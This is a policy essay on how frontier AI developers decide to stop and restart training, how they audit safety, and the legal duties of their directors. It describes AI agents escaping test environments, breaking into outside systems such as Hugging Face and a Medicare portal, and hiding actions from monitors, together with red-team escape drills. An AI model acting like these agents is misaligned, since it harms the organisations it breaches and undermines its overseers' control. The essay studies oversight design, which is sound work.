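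A developer needs a quick process for clearing false alarms and a stricter one for handling confirmed escapes. Someone with no stake in the run's schedule should decide which alarms were false, or managers will be tempted to call most of them false.

Chatham House, a British institute for international affairs, gives governments similar advice about AI crises. It recommends emergency powers that take effect automatically under predefined conditions, with outside scrutiny to prevent misuse, and exercises in which officials rehearse their decisions. It expects complete improvisation to be too slow. One of its examples is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which American-led negotiators had fully drafted years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. A developer's board could likewise approve a list of restart tests before an emergency. Chatham House concedes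 that prepared texts still depend on political will at the time, and a board would face the same difficulty.

### Stopping and restarting a reactor

A licensed operator in the control room of an American nuclear plant can shut down the reactor without a manager's consent if they judge it unsafe. The operator must also shut it down if an automatic shutdown should have happened but did not.

Both powers mattered at the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983. On 22 February the automatic shutdown system failed, but an operator shut the reactor down by hand at almost the same moment, so the staff missed the failure and later restarted the plant. Three days later the system failed again, and an operator shut the reactor down about 30 seconds afterwards. The operators used their stop authority properly on both days, but the staff should have checked whether the safety equipment had worked before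 restarting the plant.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then told plants not to restart after an unplanned shutdown until they had established its cause and checked how their safety equipment had responded. If a reactor exceeds one of its formal safety limits, the owner must shut it down and cannot restart it until the Commission agrees.

An AI developer would find the trigger for an emergency stop harder to define, because a monitor has to interpret the purpose of a model's actions, whereas reactor operators watch temperatures and pressures that engineers have measured for decades. Stopping training is easier than shutting down a reactor, whose fuel keeps producing heat afterward. A company can save a copy of the model and resume from it later, so an unnecessary stop mostly causes delay.

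### What developers have published

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan. OpenAI published the framework on 28 May, about six weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face.

Under the plan, OpenAI may learn of a possible incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether the event qualifies as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the "appropriate internal teams". Response teams then investigate the incident's cause, scope and impact, and contain it if necessary. Afterwards OpenAI works on the underlying causes, may hold a retrospective, and reports to the authorities if the law requires it.

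This is a reasonable outline of an investigation, but it leaves out most of what a crisis decision procedure needs. OpenAI does not say which roles have the authority to stop a run, what event would require them to stop it, how soon the board must be told, or what tests must be met before restarting. The plan itself may be more specific. OpenAI has good reasons to keep some security details private, but publishing a job title and a deadline would help an attacker very little.

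Eight of the twelve frameworks contain commitments to halt development, but these do not fill this gap. As METR describes them, they apply when a dangerous capability emerges before the company has suitable safeguards. That trigger depends on test results, which a company can discuss for days. A developer could keep such a commitment and still have no rule for what an engineer should do on seeing a model leave its test environment at night.

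OpenAI added some deadlines for disclosing safety incidents on 16 September. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may now flag a suspected incident for review by safety and alignment staff. OpenAI will publish cases ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, generally complex cases involving third parties, take longer and have no fixed deadline, although these incidents are the most likely to have harmed someone outside OpenAI.

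Under the original procedure, employees who thought an incident should be made public could appeal to senior leadership if colleagues overruled them. By November, disagreements over disclosure went to the Safety Advisory Group, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The group has safety expertise, but the chief executive appoints its members.

### The incidents of 2026

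OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach dates the attack to 11–13 July. OpenAI's agents had gained internet access during an evaluation, exploited software weaknesses and reached some private data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been breached, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. Axios had reported OpenAI's role by 23 July.

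Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* dates an earlier case to 18 June, when an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian Medicare portal without authorisation and opened public and private files. Australian officials said that the agent had not accessed anyone's personal data and that the portal does not handle individual medical records or payments.

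Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. It halted external cyber evaluations that month and, according to its post of 31 August, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The table counts days from the start of each incident. A dash marks a step for which these accounts give no date.

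| Incident | Event | Detection | Stop | Disclosure | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 August (day 54) | – | To the Australian government, 10 September (day 84) | – |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (day 9) | Containment from 20 July (day 9); training pauses announced 18 August (day 38) | By Hugging Face, 16 July (day 5); OpenAI's role public by 23 July (day 12) | Largest planned training run, 28 August (day 48) |
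| OpenAI: escape from a training environment | 20 September | After about 15 minutes | The run, after about 2½ hours; wider pause from the same day | By 25 September (day 5) | 1 October (day 11); announced 23 October (day 33) |
| Anthropic: three outside organisations | From April | By 30 July | External cyber evaluations, July | 30 July (three to four months after the earliest breach) | Training environments, after several weeks |

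For most of the summer, the main problem was noticing incidents. OpenAI found the Medicare access only when it reviewed its models' past activity, and Hugging Face knew of the July attack before OpenAI knew who was behind it. One of the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed on 16 September dated from the previous October. An engineer's power to stop a run doesn't help if the attack ended a week before anyone noticed. Fried and Sabin report that many security experts thought basic controls would have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them he blamed both weak internal controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models.

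The thirty days between finding the Medicare access and telling the Australian government are harder to excuse, because OpenAI already knew about the access. It may have needed time to establish what the agent had opened, and it was also checking months of activity, which eventually led it to notify more than 100 organisations. But it could have sent a two-sentence notice first. If OpenAI had applied its later twelve-business-day limit from the day it found the incident, the limit would have expired on 27 August, two weeks before it told the government. However, this case involved a third party, so it would probably have gone to the track with no fixed limit. In addition, those limits apply to publication, so OpenAI would still need a separate deadline for warning the affected organisation. State and European laws also set some reporting deadlines.

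### The September run

By September, OpenAI's monitoring had improved. A research model found a gap in the restrictions on its training environment and reached a public chatbot, apparently for help with its task. The monitoring system flagged this about 15 minutes later, and a human reviewer began examining the alert three minutes after that.

The run then continued for more than two hours. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports OpenAI's explanation that an automatic stop had failed to trigger, which left staff unsure whether to end the run. Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that the run did not need one. An operator at Salem would have drawn the opposite conclusion. According to Mediafax, OpenAI also found that staff had misread some earlier alerts, sometimes assuming that an agent had not got out at all because it had failed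 to get the information it was looking for.

OpenAI eventually shut the run down manually. It then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and committed to resuming training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", as Beaumont reported.

The pause ended on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before resuming, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents got out in several ways, some by exploiting previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also decided not to resume training the model from the September incident.

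This is much better evidence than a statement that staff had found and fixed the original fault. OpenAI looked for other ways out, which Salem's managers did not do in 1983. But it concluded only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. A difficult route might remain, or an easy one that would set off an alarm. OpenAI does not seem to have published a pass mark before testing, so outsiders cannot tell whether it chose this standard before or after seeing the results.

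Outsiders also had no chance to object. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI safety, had published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told both groups that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

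None of these accounts names the person who approved the restart or mentions a vote by the Safety and Security Committee. Altman or someone he designated probably approved it, since the 2025 appendix gives the chief executive the final decision on releases, though it does not clearly cover restarting a training run.

### Procedure or improvisation

OpenAI followed a procedure for part of its response. It had an incident plan before July, and in September the monitor, the alert and the reviewer all worked roughly as intended. The decisions to stop look much more improvised. If the plan said who could end a run, the staff on duty on 20 September did not know this or were not sure the plan applied. OpenAI revised its operating procedures afterwards.

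The conditions for restarting were even looser. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety in response to a model's escape from its test environment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* added that OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards and preparing a new Preparedness Framework while its largest run was on hold. The hold ended before the new framework appeared. OpenAI may never have meant the framework to be a condition for restarting, but in that case it had not told outsiders what the condition was.

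Anthropic's halt also seems to have been a judgement call, which its scaling policy allows when no rule requires a pause. Anthropic has not published criteria for reopening the training environments, so outsiders cannot judge whether several weeks was long enough.

An improvised pause can still be strong. In September OpenAI stopped far more than the run that had gone wrong, while a rule written in advance might have covered only that run. But executives who can stop everything at their own discretion can also decide when to resume, and the pressure to do so grows each day. OpenAI has said it will argue for international standards on when and how development should slow or stop. Those standards would do little good without an equally clear rule for resuming.

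### What safety cases and stage reviews change

On 28 September, three days before OpenAI resumed training, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because AI models are harder to predict than aircraft or reactors. OpenAI said it was still writing the framework. Its early guidelines covered technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents.

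A safety case for a run has to make claims that someone can try to disprove. Apollo Research, one of the four groups that OpenAI has brought in to assess its models, plans to test four claims of this kind, according to Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not reward a model for working covertly against its developers;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
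- models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

If an assessor disproved any one of these during a run, the argument for continuing would fail, and the company would have a trigger it had agreed to beforehand. METR will separately examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

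In November, OpenAI connected safety cases to its means of stopping a run. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that researchers must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI's new Control Room system gives each research job an identification number and checks it before the model can produce any output. Once someone orders a stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds, whatever the job's own software does. If Control Room itself fails, it blocks all output.

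Control Room deals with the mechanical failure of September. But most of the delay that day came between someone seeing the alert and anyone deciding to act, and a faster switch does not shorten that. OpenAI's other change may therefore matter more. When a research model reaches the internet, the system now pauses the work automatically, so staff no longer have to decide whether to stop it. They still have to decide whether to restart it, and OpenAI has not said who may do so. OpenAI could also test the automatic pause often and with few resources. Fifty-nine successful drills in a row would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the pause works at least 19 times in 20.

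The word "approved" also needs some caution. In late September OpenAI considered proper safety cases a goal, and about six weeks later every agentic research job needed one. OpenAI may have made quick progress, or "safety case" may now refer to a much shorter document. To know which, a reader would need to see one, with the name of the person who approved it.

The stage reviews, as OpenAI described them on 18 November, apply when a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to release. The restart of 1 October took place within the research stage, so these reviews would not have applied to it.

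OpenAI could close that gap with a practice it already has. When it accepts the remaining risk from a model, its Frontier Governance Framework requires it to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting that risk would no longer hold. If each training run's safety case listed such conditions, the occurrence of any one could cancel the job's authorisation in Control Room, and restarting would require a newly approved case. Someone not responsible for the run's schedule would have to approve it. OpenAI put research and safety under the same vice president in the summer of 2026, so it might have to choose an approver from outside that department.

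## Risk officers, auditors and staff who object

Most large companies employ people to check work that others want to finish. The usual arrangement, called the three lines model, divides duties among those who take risks, those who check them, and auditors who report to the board. Banks adopted it widely after the 2008 financial crisis. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford has worked out how AI developers could use it.

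### The three lines at an AI developer

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) puts researchers and product teams in the first line. They build the models and must also manage the resulting risks, for example by limiting who can use a model. The leaders of individual projects are responsible for this work, as are the executives above them who run research or products.

The second line consists of specialists who help those teams manage risk but also monitor and challenge them. At a bank they work under a chief risk officer, and at an AI developer most of them would be safety and security staff. They are part of management, but Schuett wants the chief risk officer to report to the board's risk committee as well as to the chief executive.

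The third line is internal audit, a team of employees who check whether everyone else's risk management works. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) stresses that this team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board. It also suggests that the team could receive complaints from whistleblowers.

In the invented case, internal auditors would check whether the directors' summary matched the test results and whether the product team had sent every release to the review group. They would not decide whether 6 successful attacks in 100 are tolerable, but their checks would have a good chance of uncovering a "limited preview" that had skipped review.

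Auditors' chance of finding a skipped review depends on which releases they can see. Suppose the developer makes 200 releases a year, large and small, and 10 of them skip a required review. Auditors who examine 30 at random from a complete log have about an 81% chance of finding at least one of the 10. If the product team gives them a list that omits everything it calls a preview, they may have no chance.

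Schuett's 2022 article summarises four weaknesses that Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto identified in 2015, mainly from banks' experience. Managers who take risks have often had stronger incentives to make profits than to avoid losses. Risk specialists can work so closely with profit-seeking colleagues that they adopt those colleagues' attitudes. They can also lack the expertise to challenge them. Internal audit depends on the skill of individual auditors.

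Reporting lines make some of these weaknesses worse. If a product manager's bonus depends on the launch date and the same executive judges both the launch and its safety, the manager has little reason to report a problem. A head of safety who reports to the head of research may never get to raise a disagreement with the chief executive. An audit chief who depends on the chief executive for a budget might spend the year reviewing password rules and never examine the release log. Schuett warns that senior management can capture internal audit even when it formally reports to the board.

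Outside auditors are harder for a company to influence, but each one is another person who could leak its secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) treats this trade-off between independence and information security as one of the main choices in setting up an audit team. Another is how often to audit, because annual audits could miss several generations of a model, while constant audits would slow everyone down.

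The three lines model is much more popular than the evidence for it warrants. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. In a survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units. But a recent audit may make managers feel safer without reducing the risk.

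### Whether independent risk officers made banks safer

Studies of banks test more directly whether independence matters. The best known, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli's *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), used company filings to build an index of the strength and independence of risk management at just over 70 of the largest American bank holding companies. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, if that officer's pay was high compared with the chief executive's, and if the board's risk committee was experienced and active.

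The main measure of danger was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 13 days. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns during the crisis. Between 1995 and 2010, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next. The index combines several features and has no natural unit, so the result cannot show how much any one of them, such as a better-paid risk officer, improves a bank's safety.

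Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid came closer to isolating the effect of the reporting line in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (2012). They measured share returns and return on equity during the crisis at 372 American banks, and had details about risk officers for a smaller group of them. Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar features of good governance, such as a high share of independent directors, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results. Independent directors may be of little use if nobody brings them bad news, although the researchers did not test that explanation.

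Neither study shows clearly that the risk officers caused the difference. Cautious banks may both appoint powerful risk officers and avoid bad loans. Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Robert Prilmeier and René Stulz found in 2012 that banks that did badly in the 1998 crisis tended to do badly again a decade later, which suggests some banks have a lasting appetite for risk. Ellul and Yerramilli reduced this problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, but a new chief executive might strengthen risk management and cut risky lending in the same year.

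The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 allowed a better test because it led to rules requiring banks above a certain size to have a board risk committee, and larger banks to have a chief risk officer as well. In research for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them. They found no evidence that either requirement reduced risk.

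Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large American banks in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) and found that those that appointed chief risk officers went on to hold more new and complex derivatives. The researchers suggest that some risk officers favoured these products, and that other managers became less careful once someone else was in charge of risk.

These findings are compatible if a risk officer's power matters more than simply having one. Dodd-Frank could require a bank to appoint a risk officer without making the chief executive listen. Power may not matter either, and the earlier studies may instead reflect the habits of careful banks. The evidence therefore gives fairly good reason to doubt that a new title or committee helps by itself, and weaker reason to believe that a direct line to the board helps.

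These findings may not apply directly to AI developers. The studies mostly measured losses to the banks and their shareholders, who had good reason to want the risk officer to succeed. The worst harm from an AI model would fall on outsiders, so a developer's directors have less financial reason to support a risk officer who costs the company money.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

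On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes in full. The layers resemble the three lines, with an outside auditor and the board added.

| Layer in the accord | Closest part of the three lines | What the accord leaves open |
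|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models during training and deployment and keep them from hacking other systems | Research and product teams | How strict the controls must be |
| An internal team that checks the controls and ensures that problems are fixed | A mixture of safety staff and internal audit | Who appoints, pays and dismisses the team |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Outside assurance, beyond the three lines | Qualifications, access, methods and publication |
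| An independent committee of the board that receives reports and ensures that problems are fixed | The board | What the committee must do about a serious finding |

If the internal team is responsible for getting a faulty monitor repaired, it will later have to judge whether its own repair worked. A company could avoid this conflict by having auditors do the checking and safety staff do the repairs, which the accord would allow.

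A larger gap is that the internal and external checks assess whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose the engineers in the invented case designed their filters to stop 94% of attacks, and the filters do. An auditor could truthfully report that they work as intended, although the board's tolerance requires 99.5%. The four layers also don't require anyone to recommend against a release, or an executive to answer such a recommendation, so a company could comply fully and still override its safety staff.

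The accord also has no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Companies may choose and pay their own auditors and keep the reports private, so the public may have to rely on a company's word that it passed. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define a conflict of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then report favourably on them, or agree to an audit scope that leaves out the main dangers. Her company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out, but the problem she describes is real.

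It is equally unclear what makes a board committee independent. Even if every committee member at Meta or SpaceX were an outsider, they would know that Zuckerberg or Musk could replace them.

Legislation may close some of these gaps. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Illinois already requires safety audits, that California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and that Congress is considering similar provisions in the FRONTIER Act. The law firm also warns that the signatories' plan to meet regularly and set standards could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination among developers to slow the pace of AI.

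There was little compliance to assess by early December. On 3 December, nine weeks after the signing, administration officials met the companies and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance by then.

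A company that keeps to these dates could hire its auditor a month before it has a standard for the auditor to test. The deadlines also cover hiring and meetings, which are the easiest steps to verify and, on the evidence from Dodd-Frank, perhaps the least useful. Some signatories had started earlier. OpenAI already had a board safety committee and had brought in outside assessors in November. A published audit that found something wrong, with the committee's response attached, would be a better early sign of compliance.

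### The preparedness team

OpenAI's record since the summer of 2026 shows how hard it is to judge from outside whether a company's safety staff are still independent. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had, at the end of July, disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026): "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team."

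The two sides agree that senior staff now lead the work separately for different dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI says its leaders in these areas all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin's original article said that no single team now had an overview of all the risks, while OpenAI maintains that the team still exists. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin's publication conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

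Safety and research share a vice president. Who can now write an assessment that covers every danger and send it to someone else is a more important question than whether "disbanded" is the right word. Specialists who work closely with engineers may understand a problem better, but they may also come to share the engineers' deadlines, the weakness that Arndorfer and Minto saw in banks. No public evidence shows that the reorganisation changed any particular recommendation.

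OpenAI had reorganised its safety staff in a similar way in May 2024, when it closed its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. It said it was integrating the group across its research. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for alleged leaks. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, said it had struggled to get computing power despite a promise of 20% of the company's total.

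### Three dismissals in the autumn of 2026

Around 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside group that investigated the Hugging Face breach. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases. Balesni studied misaligned behaviour and was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it.

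They published their account in a letter, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a third body called the Mission Advisory Council. Each of the three had a different explanation to give:

- Korbak said he had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts, which the company was still writing during the investigation. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, without details and with "nothing" in writing.
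- Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He understood OpenAI to be implying that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She said she had asked for the access to end, that the IT staff had failed to remove it, and that she reported herself within minutes of opening a sensitive message by accident.

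Korbak believed the real reason was his repeated warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning. The letter asked OpenAI to preserve that ability, keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. The researchers feared that remaining staff would stop speaking openly because they could no longer tell what was allowed.

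OpenAI's research leaders replied in a note the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the firings had anything to do with safety concerns, and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising such concerns and forgives mistakes made in good faith. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the note in full. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the company prefers to keep employment matters private and gave no further details of what the three had done.

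An outsider cannot tell from this record who is right. OpenAI may hold evidence that it cannot publish without exposing secrets or other employees, and the letter gives the researchers' side. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition for pacing AI development, so open disagreement was evidently common at the company. But all three researchers did work that could cost OpenAI money or embarrass it, and Korbak had helped outsiders investigate its worst known incident.

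Documents could settle some of the dispute. If the rules on talking to METR were as clear as OpenAI says, there should be a policy dated before Korbak's messages. His account becomes much stronger if OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards. Someone independent of the managers who dismissed him would have to compare the dates, and the Safety and Security Committee is the obvious candidate. But the published reply to the researchers' letter came from OpenAI's research leaders, not from any of the bodies it was addressed to.

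The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but METR was among the four groups that began assessments inside the company in November. The effect on other employees is harder to measure because researchers who decide to keep quiet leave no record. Even justified dismissals can deter people from objecting if colleagues never learn the reason.

### What protects a dissenter in practice

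An employee who doubts that a model is safe can lose a lot of money by objecting. For example, a researcher with $4 million in unvested shares who sees a 5% chance of being dismissed for objecting would face an expected loss of $200,000, while nearly all of the benefit would go to other people. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former employee who revealed the Bing test, said he gave up his shares in OpenAI to be free to criticise it. Whistleblower laws offer some protection, but they mostly help after a company has retaliated, whereas a board can lower the risk beforehand.

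Directors need a regular way to hear from safety staff without executives present. In the Bing case, they depended on a chance meeting in a corridor. If a committee met the head of safety alone every month, such conversations would be routine, whereas asking for a special meeting signals distrust. Informal contact offers much less protection. Balesni says he had been in touch with board members, but he still lost his job. Staff also need a confidential way to speak during a crisis. According to Transformer, the Washington Post reported that employees had none during the investigation into Altman's conduct that followed his dismissal in 2023.

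Requiring executives to give written reasons for rejecting advice would help. If the chief executive had to answer the review group's recommendation of 15 February in writing, with a copy to the committee before 1 March, the directors would learn of the disagreement while they could still act. The reviewers could also point out any error in the reply. Some executives would fear that a court might later read these documents, so they might settle more disagreements by telephone. Blocking a release until the written answer is on file would limit this practice.

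The same practice would help when a company dismisses someone. A written statement of the rule and the conduct that broke it would have given Korbak a specific claim to contest. If OpenAI's case is as strong as it says, the statement would also have helped the company, because a director could have checked the case.

Control over appointment and dismissal probably matters most, since an executive who can replace the reviewers can eventually get different advice. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the whole Safety Advisory Group. The company's board could require the committee's consent to appoint or remove the group's chair, the head of safety and the head of internal audit, and could let the committee set their pay. Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers had some job security because they were co-founders, but an ordinary employee in the post would need it in writing.

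Directors could not sensibly approve every dismissal of a junior researcher. A narrower rule might cover anyone who had signed a safety recommendation or raised a formal concern in the previous year. The committee would read the reasons and hear from the employee before the dismissal took effect. The company could still cut off the employee's access to sensitive systems immediately. Some people would file weak complaints to protect their jobs, so the committee should be able to uphold a dismissal quickly when the evidence supports it. The committee would also need its own lawyer or investigator, or it would be relying on a summary from the managers who wanted the employee to leave.

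## What directors, executives and companies answer for in law

A board committee that ignored a dismissed researcher's complaint would usually face little legal risk. American corporate law protects directors' decisions even when they turn out badly, and mostly leaves it to shareholders to challenge them. Since 2025, new statutes have given public officials some power over AI developers, but the penalties apply to the companies rather than the people who make the decisions.

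### Directors and the duty of oversight

Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. The duty of oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal violations and similar problems to their attention. He also wrote that a claim for breach of this duty is possibly the hardest in corporate law to win.

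Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty of oversight in 2006. A shareholder must show either that the directors made no real attempt to create a reporting system, or that they had one and consciously ignored it. The directors must have known that they were failing to do their job, so carelessness is not enough. A company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for this kind of bad faith.

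Two cases show what can survive a motion to dismiss. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the ice cream maker Blue Bell had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received repeated warnings, but the board had no food safety committee and did not regularly discuss food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold only food. In 2021 a lower Delaware court applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee had direct responsibility for aircraft safety, and the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem.

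Both cases settled, Blue Bell's for $60 million and Boeing's for $237.5 million. Insurers paid the Boeing settlement, so Boeing's directors paid nothing themselves.

Safety is at least as central to a frontier AI developer as it is to an aircraft maker, so a board with no way of hearing about dangerous models would be exposed to shareholder lawsuits. OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this, OpenAI through its foundation's safety committee and Anthropic through a policy of sending risk reports to its board. A shareholder of either company would therefore have to prove that directors received a serious warning and knowingly did nothing.

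In the invented case, the directors could be liable if their two-page summary mentioned the four-week delay that the review group wanted, and they read it, understood that the release would break the law and let it go ahead. They probably would not be liable if the summary left the recommendation out. This gives directors an incentive to avoid written objections, which would help them supervise but would also be the best evidence against them.

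Delaware judges have mostly limited directors' duty of oversight to breaches of law, and in 2009 one dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored the risks of subprime mortgages. Shareholders hire directors to oversee business risks that are large but lawful. California's Senate Bill 53 may have widened the duty for directors of AI developers, because a company that breaks its own safety framework now also breaks a statute. No court has yet ruled on this.

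### Why outsiders can rarely use it

The oversight claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder brings it on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. The shareholder must usually first show that most of the directors could not judge the claim impartially.

Suppose the model released on 1 March contributes to an epidemic that costs the public $100 billion, but victims prove only $500 million against the developer. Shareholders could seek to recover that $500 million and the company's own losses from the directors. They could not seek the remaining $99.5 billion, and the victims would have no claim under this duty. The relatives of people who died on the Boeing flights had to sue the company separately.

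Shareholders also need documents to support their claims. The Boeing plaintiffs obtained more than 600,000 pages before they filed their complaint. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' right to inspect company records, mostly to formal papers such as board minutes and presentations. Those papers usually would not include a safety recommendation that never reached the board.

Other states can make it even harder for shareholders to sue on a company's behalf. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024. Texas now lets public companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% of the stock for bringing such suits.

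### What public benefit status adds

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance profit, the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Those people might include a member of the public harmed by a model, but the statute expressly gives them no right to sue.

Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which a small fund could hold. OpenAI is still private, and 2% of a company worth $1.25 trillion is $25 billion, so only its largest investors could sue.

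Even if a claimant qualifies to sue, the test is lenient toward directors, and almost any reasoned release decision would pass it. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest, and not so bad that no sensible person would have approved it.

Public benefit status does very little to compel a board to be careful, but it protects directors who choose to be. If investors sued Anthropic's directors for delaying a profitable model by six weeks, the directors could answer that the law required them to weigh the public's interests too. Directors of an ordinary company would have to argue that the delay served shareholders in the long run. Courts usually accept that argument, but it is a less certain defence.

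### The attorneys general's conditions for OpenAI

OpenAI's directors also answer to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, because a nonprofit controls the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the beneficiaries of OpenAI's mission as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both attorneys general could have opposed OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but they let it proceed with conditions.

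The most important condition requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' financial interests or anything else. This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. A director who voted against a four-week delay because it would upset investors would break the rule, but one who voted the same way out of a sincere belief that an early release served the mission would not.

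Several other conditions support it:

- The Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit and keeps its power to halt a release.
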